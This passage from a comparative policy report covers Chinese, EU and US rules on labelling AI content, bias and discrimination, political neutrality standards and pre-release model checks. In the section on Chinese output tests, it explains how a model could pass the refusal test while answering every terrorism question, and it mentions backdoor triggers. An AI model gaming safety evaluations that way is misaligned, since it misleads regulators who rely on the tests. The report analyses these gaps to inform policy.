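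California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is much closer to the European rules. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. The hidden disclosure gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The law does not cover text. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* gives the law's start date as January 2026, but a later amendment, AB 853, moved it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 also starts to apply.

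### The file

The Chinese standard stores the implicit label in a metadata field called "AIGC", for AI-generated content. It has seven parts.

| Part | What it contains | In the mayor clip, before upload |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly, 3 for suspected | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generating service | The video service |
| ProduceID | The service's unique number for the content | A number for this clip |
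| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the service | A digital signature, or nothing |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform | The video service again |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content | Same as ProduceID |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Nothing |

Under the EU code, the same clip needs two layers of marking. The metadata must record that the content is AI-generated, with a digital signature and a time stamp so that software can detect tampering. The company must also hide a watermark in the picture or sound. Bontcheva and colleagues require both because they think no single technique yet meets all four requirements of Article 50(2). Plain text has nowhere to put metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

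China requires less here. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, and the standard makes the signature optional. Without a signature, the label is a line of text in the file that someone could change or copy into another video. But the Chinese rules allow companies to do more. A generator could fill in the seven parts of the Chinese label, add signed European metadata and include a watermark.

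The most likely format for the signed metadata is C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. A C2PA record lists a file's history, such as which program created it and what edits followed. The program that writes the record calculates a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a certificate that identifies the signer. The EU code's measures on metadata do not name C2PA, but *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), from the news media standards body IPTC, reads the measure on provenance as referring to it.

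An image file can hold both C2PA records and Chinese labels. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) describes the method that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, chose for images. The method uses XMP, a metadata format that Western photo software already reads, and keeps the Chinese fields under a separate prefix. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that TC260 issued six guides, which also cover text, audio, video and metadata security.

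Some of the information would translate easily. IPTC has a standard tag for AI-generated images and video, and IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* lists Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google among the companies that use it. C2PA is also adopting the tag. Software could convert a Chinese Label value of 1 into this tag and back. Values 2 and 3 are harder to convert because they record a platform's guess about a file, while the IPTC tag records how the file was made.

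The provider codes are a bigger obstacle. TC260 adopted its rules for them on 14 March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *China*, 2025). A European detector would need access to the Chinese system to match a code to a company name. The standard allows a foreign company to write its plain name instead, but a plain name doesn't prove the company's identity. C2PA proves identity through certificates from approved issuers. To rely on these certificates, Chinese regulators would have to accept a list of issuers controlled by a mostly Western coalition, or persuade the coalition to add Chinese ones.

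Another conflict arises when the clip reaches a platform, because China requires the platform to write its own name and number into the metadata. This changes the file, so an earlier C2PA signature may no longer match. The platform can sign a new record that contains the old one, but only if it supports C2PA. The Chinese standard also keeps only one label per file. If the clip moved to a second platform, that platform's name would presumably replace the first one's, whereas C2PA could preserve both.

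Companies are further from a common system for watermarks, because each watermark generally needs its own detector. Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is a public marker in the content that shows which detector to use.

### The platform

When the agency uploads its clip in China, Article 6 of the Labelling Measures requires the platform to check the file and display a notice that depends on what it finds.

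| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Label value |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares the content | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither of these, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Platform suspects that it is AI-generated | 3 |

App stores must also ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling materials.

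In the EU, a platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not bind it. In its guidelines, the Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly fills this gap. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must reduce certain risks to society, and the law lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so. These platforms can choose other ways, and smaller platforms have no such duty.

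No federal law requires American platforms to label the mayor clip. From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853 will require large platforms to detect provenance data and show users that it exists, and will bar them from knowingly removing it.

China's third category depends on forensic detection, which means recognising AI-generated content from traces in the picture or sound, without any deliberate mark. In June 2026, European experts (Bontcheva and colleagues) found this technology too immature to meet the requirements of Article 50(2). They allow companies to show its results only to verified experts, while Chinese platforms have to show theirs to the public.

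Even a good detector would flag many genuine videos as AI-generated. Suppose 1% of uploads with no label or declaration are AI-generated, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of genuine videos. Out of a million such uploads, it would flag 9,500 AI-generated videos and 19,800 genuine ones, so about two-thirds of the "suspected" notices would be wrong. A platform could require stronger evidence before displaying a notice, but it would then miss more AI-generated videos.

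### The viewer

A viewer in China should see a label in the clip's opening frame and a notice around the video. A viewer in the EU should see an icon or label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". Under the EU code, the agency must make the icon or label noticeable without a click, show it at the start and after any interruption, and repeat it at regular intervals where possible.

One video label could meet both the Chinese standard and the EU code. It would show a prominent "AI" with the word "generated" beside it in letters at least 54 pixels high, in a corner of the opening frame, and would reappear after every break. A shared audio label would be a little harder, because the EU code accepts a short tone in place of a spoken notice only if the company also teaches the public what the tone means. A company using the Chinese Morse signal in Europe would therefore need to run an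 information campaign there.

European viewers can also check a suspicious clip themselves. Signatories to the code must offer a detector for their own marks, usually for free, and must let the general public use it if the public may see the content. The Labelling Measures do not require public detectors, so Chinese viewers have to rely on the platform's judgement.

Voluntary labelling worked poorly before Article 50 began requiring marks in the EU. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate watermarking in only a minority. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and they had to open the description to find out. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published a larger test of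 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, in which about 30% of the posts got a label. These tests are not evidence about compliance on Chinese platforms.

Many marks also disappear through ordinary use. Metadata is the most fragile, because a screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without it, and many platforms discard it when they compress an upload. Viewers can crop out a visible label in the corner. A watermark is part of the picture, so it usually survives compression and light cropping, but heavy editing can destroy it and a determined person can often remove it. The EU code requires companies to test their marks against changes such as cropping, mirroring, compression and filming the screen, but it does not set a maximum error rate.

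Article 10 of China's labelling rules forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Signatories to the EU code promise not to sell such tools, and, except for open-source systems, their terms of use must prohibit tampering with metadata. Anyone else who strips the metadata may break those terms without breaking Article 50. Because so many marks get lost or removed, a missing label is weak evidence that a video is real.

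### Sexual images without consent

If the clip had shown the mayor naked, a label would have done little to reduce the harm. All three jurisdictions have rules against such material, but the rules apply at different stages.

The EU AI Act's December 2026 ban on intimate images covers systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. The obvious targets are "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs. But the ban also covers a general-purpose generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without major technical changes, and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The amendment's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse and filtering its output. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material.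 The ban does not cover cartoonish images, and it makes no exception for labelled ones.

The US Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this duty. The act does not ban the apps that make the images.

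China relies on broader rules. Its Civil Code forbids people to violate someone's rights over their likeness by faking it with information technology, and its criminal law punishes the distribution of pornography. Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions only requires a service that edits faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person and get consent. This is weaker than the summary by Tech Jack Solutions, which describes the provisions as requiring notice and consent before anyone edits a person's face or voice.

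These rules overlap most on the publication of realistic sexual fakes of identifiable people. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make sharing them a crime by June 2027, which would bring European law closer to the American act. However, American and European law prohibit these fakes because the person shown did not consent, while Chinese law would prohibit a pornographic video even if everyone in it had agreed. All three governments also criminalise sexual images of children, regardless of consent.

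### Surveillance and censorship

Critics can object that a mark meant to inform viewers could also help police identify who made a clip. The mayor clip's metadata includes a unique number that the generating service assigned to the clip. Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, in Sidley's *Regulations on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), requires the service to verify its users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number. If the service records which account made each clip, an official who dislikes a satirical video could use the number to find the account and then the person behind it, even if the file contains no name.

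Labels could also help the government censor content. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan described the Measures' purpose as stopping the spread of "false and harmful information" as far as possible. The government has much influence over what counts as harmful. Labelling real protest footage as "suspected" AI-generated content could discredit the footage even if the platform left it up.

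The European code partly addresses this, because it shows that a company can mark content without identifying the person who made it. The metadata only has to record that the content is AI-generated. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to add the name of the system and the time of creation, but not privacy-sensitive information. Companies may log output, but they must let users control what is logged and for how long. The code creates no general duty to keep prompts, and detectors must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it. Governments that wanted a common mark could limit it to the fact that AI produced the content.

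This would keep personal information out of the mark, but other Chinese law would still require platforms and generators to check identities and keep logs. California, like China, requires a unique number. Privacy safeguards do not help someone whose genuine video carries a "suspected" notice, and the Labelling Measures contain no procedure for challenging such a notice.

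## Discrimination and bias

China, the EU and the US all have rules against bias or discrimination in AI, but their shared terms are more misleading here than on any other subject in this comparison. In EU law, checking a system for bias means looking for data that could put women or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage. In US federal policy since 2025, it has mostly meant checking whether a chatbot has a political slant. Chinese regulators use "discrimination" for both unfair treatment and insulting content.

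### Three meanings

Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool to sort 1,000 applications, half of them from women. The tool has no data on applicants' sex, but it marks down anyone who has taken a long break from work. Many more women than men have taken one, often to look after children.

| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 180 of 450 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
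| Career break | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All applicants | 185 of 500 (37%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

A man and a woman with the same record have the same chance, so the tool treats them equally. It would treat them unequally if it deducted points for being female. But the outcomes are unequal, because a woman's overall chance is about three-quarters of a man's. American lawyers call unequal treatment "disparate treatment" and unequal outcomes "disparate impact". European law makes roughly the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

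Political slant is a separate problem from discrimination in decisions such as hiring, because it concerns what a model says. A chatbot is slanted if it writes poems praising one party's senators but refuses to write them about the other party's, even if it treats all its users alike.

The employer could close the gap by ignoring career breaks or by setting a lower standard for women. A lower standard would equalize outcomes by treating the sexes unequally. Much of the American dispute is about whether laws against unequal outcomes push employers into such unequal treatment.

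### China: protected traits, prices and platform work

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires companies to take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, build and improve models, and provide the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China's text names eight traits: "ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation, health". The list is open-ended because it finishes with a word that means "and so on". Compared with the April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, the final list adds health and drops race.

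EU equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. China's list also includes sex, ethnicity, belief and age, and its health category may partly overlap with disability. It also includes region and occupation, which the directives do not cover, but does not mention sexual orientation.

Article 4 does not define discrimination, so it is unclear whether unequal outcomes count. The national standard on generative AI services treats discrimination mainly as a kind of content. The keyword lists it requires might catch a chatbot's insults about people from a particular province, but would not show that a ranking included too few women.

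In a question-and-answer document on the Interim Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China explained the rules by saying that generative AI had brought economic opportunities but also false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems, and bias and discrimination. The regulator presents discrimination as one of several risks to manage while the industry grows.

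The Recommendation Provisions are more specific. Article 21 bans "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms of sale based on consumers' tendencies and trading habits (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The typical case is a travel app that charges a loyal customer 600 yuan for a room it offers to others for 500, because the customer's past behaviour shows that they rarely compare prices. The customer need not belong to a protected group. A discount for new customers might still be lawful, because the article bans only unreasonable differences. The AI Act has no such rule, although EU consumer law requires sellers to tell people when software has personalised a price.

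Article 20 requires platforms to protect the pay, rest and holidays of people who get their work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms must also improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, working time and rewards. The article is about decent conditions for all workers and does not mention differences between groups, so an algorithm that gave every courier impossible deadlines would breach it without discriminating against anyone.

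Articles 20 and 21 have no fixed penalty. The Provisions set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for some other breaches, but for these two articles they refer officials to other laws. The draft also banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that platforms attach to people to choose content for them. That ban would have come closer to American and European discrimination law, but Toner and colleagues note that the final version dropped it.

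### The European Union: examining data for bias

The AI Act addresses discrimination mainly through its duties for high-risk systems. In employment, Annex III covers software that targets job adverts, filters applications, evaluates candidates, helps decide on promotion or dismissal, or allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits. It also covers systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits, assess people's creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance. The task allocation provision is one of the closer matches with China's Article 20, since both apply to software that assigns jobs to couriers.

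Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. The article specifically mentions feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, an employer might retrain a hiring tool on data about people the tool had recommended. Its past recommendations would then influence its later predictions of who makes a good employee.

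Finding bias against a group is hard without knowing who belongs to it. But EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* added in 2026, allows companies to use this data to find and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

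The Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, but does not require them to look for bias. China's Article 4, by contrast, requires companies to prevent discrimination but does not specify what data they may use to detect it.

The ban on social scoring is separate from the high-risk rules and has applied to both companies and public authorities since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A system breaks the ban if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A housing office that used AI to reject tenants because of their posts about football would probably break it. A bank that checks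 an applicant's debts before granting a loan would not, because the debts are relevant to the loan. Neither the Interim Measures nor the Recommendation Provisions contain anything similar.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the reasons. They state that hiring systems can perpetuate historical discrimination, for example against women, disabled people and some ethnic groups, and that social scoring can exclude whole groups from society. Even so, the 2026 amendment postponed the Article 10 duties for hiring, credit and public services to December 2027.

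### The United States: from civil rights to ideological neutrality

In section 7 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden told federal civil rights offices to discuss how to use their powers against "algorithmic discrimination" (White House, 2023). The secretary of labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing secretary had 180 days to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. The order also encouraged two financial regulators to require lenders to check their models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups". These measures relied on existing civil rights laws and gave job applicants no new rights. The White House argued that Americans could trust AI to advance civil rights only if its developers and users had to meet standards against unlawful discrimination.

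After Trump revoked Biden's order, "bias" took on another meaning in federal policy. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14179, 2025) calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also requires a review of Biden-era policies, which could lead agencies to suspend or rescind their work on discrimination.

Three months later, the White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), Trump's Executive Order 14281, made it federal policy to eliminate liability for unequal outcomes, known as disparate-impact liability, "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give low priority to enforcing it, including under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law against employment discrimination. They also had to review pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on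 it.

Trump argues that equality means the same opportunities, not the same results. The White House contends that disparate-impact law creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination whenever groups have different results. It says employers then avoid useful tests or balance their workforce by race to prevent lawsuits, and that this balancing is itself discrimination.

This argument exaggerates how strict the law is. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that employers are not liable if business necessity justifies the policy. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so they could not lawfully fix the hiring tool by setting a lower cut-off for women. The argument is stronger as a point about incentives, because some employers may find it cheaper to aim quietly for balanced numbers than to prove business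 necessity in court.

A president cannot repeal this part of the law, which Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* and Congress's 1991 amendment of Title VII. Individuals can still sue, but government agencies have often brought or supported these cases. *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critique by The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, objects that the order pushes agencies to drop cases and ask courts to lift existing settlements.

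Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, July 2025), addresses political slant by requiring federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

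Trump's examples of the problem were a major model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The historical pictures were plainly inaccurate and the refusal treated races unequally, so a person could object to both without sharing Trump's politics.

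The order goes much further in defining "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), its main example of an ideological dogma. The definition covers discrimination by race or sex, but also "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", concepts that many people use to explain discrimination. The Leadership Conference (2025) replied that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for people.

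The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turns the order into contract terms. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report biased answers. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance in May.

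Agencies can also ask a vendor for the results of its "bias evaluations". The memorandum's example is a test with paired prompts on political topics, such as requests for arguments for and against gun control. A company could do very well on this test and know nothing about how its model treats women's job applications. Its results would be almost useless for complying with Article 10 of the AI Act, which also requires an examination for bias.

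### Colorado's law and the "false results" objection

Colorado's 2024 law covered both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. Trump argued in Executive Order 14365 that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, distinguishes protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

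The objection is weak for the hiring tool. If people who have taken career breaks do the job as well as others, the tool's scores were wrong, and ignoring the breaks would make the scores more accurate. If career breaks do predict poor performance, ignoring them would make the scores less accurate. But Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, and Trump's quotation omits the word "unlawful". An employer with a good business reason could have argued that the difference was lawful.

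Tech Policy Press' *How Trump’s AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* argues that the order has less to do with AI than with Trump's wider campaign against disparate-impact liability. Order 14281, issued eight months earlier, supports this reading because it directed the attorney general to look for ways to challenge state laws that impose this liability, whether or not they involved AI.

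Colorado's 2024 law will never take effect because the state replaced it weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin attributes the change to fears of overregulation, and sees the same fears in Trump's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to carry out impact assessments, but gives consumers certain rights and requires transparency and documentation when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

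### The hiring tool in three legal systems

Suppose a woman with a career break does not get a recommendation and wants to challenge the tool.

In China, her position depends on who runs the scoring system. The Interim Measures do not cover a system that an employer keeps in-house. If an online job platform ranks the candidates, the Recommendation Provisions probably apply. The platform must then explain an algorithm that has a major influence on users' interests and provide a channel for complaints. But the Provisions' article on prices protects consumers, and the one on platform work protects people to whom a platform gives work, so neither helps her. The Employment Promotion Law forbids employers to reject women, or to hold them to a higher standard, because of their sex. This should prohibit a tool that deducts points for being female, but it is much less clear that it would prohibit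 a rule on career breaks that applies to everyone.

She has a stronger case in the EU, even before the high-risk duties begin. A 2006 directive prohibits indirect sex discrimination in employment, where a neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. If she shows facts that suggest such a disadvantage, the employer must prove that the rule is justified. From December 2027, the tool's provider will also have to examine its data for bias, and the employer will have to tell applicants about the tool. The provider can check for differences by sex without relying on Article 4a, because sex is not a special category of data. To check whether the tool also disadvantages people who took breaks because of illness, the provider would probably need health data, and Article 4a would apply.

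In the US, she can sue under Title VII. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact, and the women's rate here is 76% of the men's. The employer would then have to show that the rule on career breaks is related to the job and a business necessity. Even if it succeeded, she could win by showing that the employer had refused an equally effective method that did less harm to women. But since Order 14281, she can expect little help from federal agencies and may have to pay for the case herself. The agencies can still act against a tool that deducts points for being female, because the order doesn't change the rules on unequal treatment.

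If the employer is in Colorado, the new law may also apply from January. Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to work out which of their tools the law covers and what notices, records and review processes they need. The Unbiased AI Principles would matter only if a federal agency bought the tool and the tool used a language model. Even then, ignoring career breaks would be hard to describe as an ideological judgment.

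All three jurisdictions therefore object to marking applicants down for being female, but this agreement comes mainly from employment laws that are older than generative AI. If the three governments promised each other to prevent "discriminatory AI", each could keep its own definition of the term, and nobody would have to change the tool.

### Neutrality and socialist core values

In this area, Chinese and US federal rules are most alike in structure on political content. Each government has written a standard for what a model may say and made companies responsible for meeting it. The Chinese standard, in the same Article 4 as the list of traits, requires companies to uphold "socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, equality, patriotism and friendship. These terms are so vague that the list of banned content that follows them matters more in practice.

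| | Article 4, Interim Measures | Order 14319 and M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Large language models that federal agencies buy, except for national security systems |
| Content | No incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, no harm to the national image, and no other illegal content | Truthful answers, and no hidden partisan or ideological judgments |
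| A way to keep a political slant | None for banned content | Disclose it, or provide it when users ask |
| Consequence of a breach | Authorities can order corrections and suspend the service | The agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model |
| End date | None | 11 December 2027 for the memorandum, unless the budget office extends it |

The US and Chinese rules differ greatly in scope and coercion. An American company can sell the public a socialist, conservative or feminist chatbot without breaching the principles, and Trump's order acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot that calls for an end to Communist Party rule.

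The American standard could still influence products outside government, because a vendor may prefer to build one model for all its customers. But the memorandum allows agencies to avoid this by asking for tools that add their own instructions to a general model.

The rules also differ in content. China's protects the state and its political system from criticism, while the US neutrality principle is meant to stop developers from secretly favouring a side. But the US standard is not entirely neutral, because the order names DEI as a dogma and gives no example from the political right. The official who decides whether an answer about systemic racism is factual or ideological also works for an administration that has already taken a position on it.

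Both standards could affect the same product. Under M-26-04, agencies may ask vendors to disclose any changes they made to a model to comply with another government's rules. A company that adjusted its model to satisfy China's Article 4 and then offered the same version to a US agency might have to disclose those adjustments. The wording covers every government except the US federal one, so the agency could also ask about changes made for the EU or Colorado.

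## Security checks before a model is released

A pre-release check is a test or report that a developer must, or can choose to, complete before releasing a new model to the public. The three governments' checks differ greatly. Chinese officials examine a service and in practice decide whether it can launch. The EU requires developers to assess their own models and supervises how they do it. The US federal government invites developers to give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days.

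To compare the procedures, suppose a company with subsidiaries in Shanghai, Dublin and San Francisco trains a language model called Heron and plans to launch it as a public chatbot in China, the EU and the US on 1 June 2027. Heron has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. It answers in Chinese and English and is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

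### China: a filing that works like a licence

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if they offer generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". A 2018 regulation lists forums, chat rooms and live streaming as examples of services that fit this description, along with any other channel through which people can voice opinions or organise. Regulators seem to apply Article 17 to almost every public chatbot.

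The April 2023 draft demanded both from every generative service, and demanded them before launch. The final article has a narrower trigger and leaves out the word "before". This made little difference to chatbots, because the CAC set up a separate filing for generative AI services, and companies complete it before they open to the public. For Heron, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The Shanghai subsidiary tests the model itself or hires an outside tester, and writes a security assessment.
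2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's Shanghai office with its user agreement, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. Officials review the documents and put their own questions to the model. The application then goes to the national CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the application, it gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.
5. Within ten working days of launch, the company also files its algorithm under the Recommendation Provisions. The regulator has 30 working days to accept this filing or explain what is missing.

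The Interim Measures set no time limit for the first four steps. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), that the company's model failed the officials' test the first time. The company didn't get a clear reason, so it asked its competitors what they had done, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

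The CAC can stop a chatbot's launch by not issuing a number, because a company that opens a chatbot without completing the generative AI filing risks an order to suspend it. "Filing" is therefore a misleading name. It fits the algorithm filing in step 5 better, where a company more or less informs the government and carries on.

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. Companies that build an app on a model someone else has already filed can use a shorter registration with the local office, and the CAC counts these registrations separately. These figures show that the check is routine and that many companies pass it, but not how strict it is, because the CAC does not publish how many applications it turned down or how many companies gave up.

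### The Chinese output tests

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes how companies should test a model's answers. The standard supports filing and registration, according to its introduction in the State Administration for Market Regulation text. The company writes three banks of questions, then tests the model on random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
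|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Safety of answers, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The main question bank must cover 31 types of risk, most of which concern what a model says rather than what it could help someone do. It needs at least 50 questions on each type of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 on each of the other risks. The company must update all three banks at least once a month.

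Suppose 940 of the 1,000 Heron answers that people judge are acceptable, as are 925 of the 1,000 that software judges. Heron refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But it also refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer (7%), which is too many to pass. Many of the 21 are about Chinese history and ethnic customs, because the company's keyword filter blocks anything that looks sensitive. The company has to loosen the filter and test again.

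For this last test, the bank of questions the chatbot must answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China. The chatbot has to give answers on these subjects that officials will accept, which is much harder.

However, the pass marks apply to each test as a whole, not to each type of risk, so a model can pass despite failing on one type. In a refusal bank of the minimum size, 20 of the 500 questions could be about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 300 would contain 12 of them on average, and the pass mark allows 15 wrong answers. A model that answered every terrorism question and refused all the rest would usually pass. Officials who ask their own questions might notice this problem, but a company that only follows the standard might not.

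The standard also covers computer security. Companies must regularly look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and audit the software they build on. They must separate the computers used for training from those that serve users, and repeat the in-house safety assessment after every important update. American and European security engineers would have few objections to these requirements.

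Article 17 has a large gap. Like the rest of the Interim Measures, it applies only to public services, so a company that just publishes a model's weights probably doesn't need to file.

### The European Union: notification, self-assessment and a report

The EU's procedure starts much earlier, with the amount of computing used in training. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations with decimal numbers.

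A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For Heron this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.7 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about four times the threshold. Heron would cross the line after some 4.2 trillion tokens, a quarter of the way through its training.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The company can do the calculation above before training begins, so it should notify the Commission around the start of training, perhaps a year before launch. The company may argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

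Compute is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. But a company can calculate compute before there is a model to test. The Commission may change the threshold as technology develops.

Once a model has this status, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

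The Act leaves the details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in some other adequate way. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, the Dublin subsidiary would do the following:

1. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, it completes a "framework", a document that sets out how it will judge risks, what level it will accept and what it will do above that level. The AI Office gets a copy within five business days.
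2. It tests the model during development and before launch. It must bring in independent outside evaluators, unless Heron is sufficiently similar to a model already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.
3. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or not release it.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with the results of the tests and the reasons for going ahead, by the day of launch.

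The code allows a company acting in good faith to send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one on time. For a launch on Tuesday 1 June, the full report could arrive on 22 June, after Europeans have been using Heron for three weeks. The company decides whether to release the model, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the release or reply. It does have to give the regulator its reasons in writing, and the regulator can later hold it to them.

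The European Commission's AI Office reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most relevant providers have signed the code. Among the American companies, Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

### What the AI Office can do

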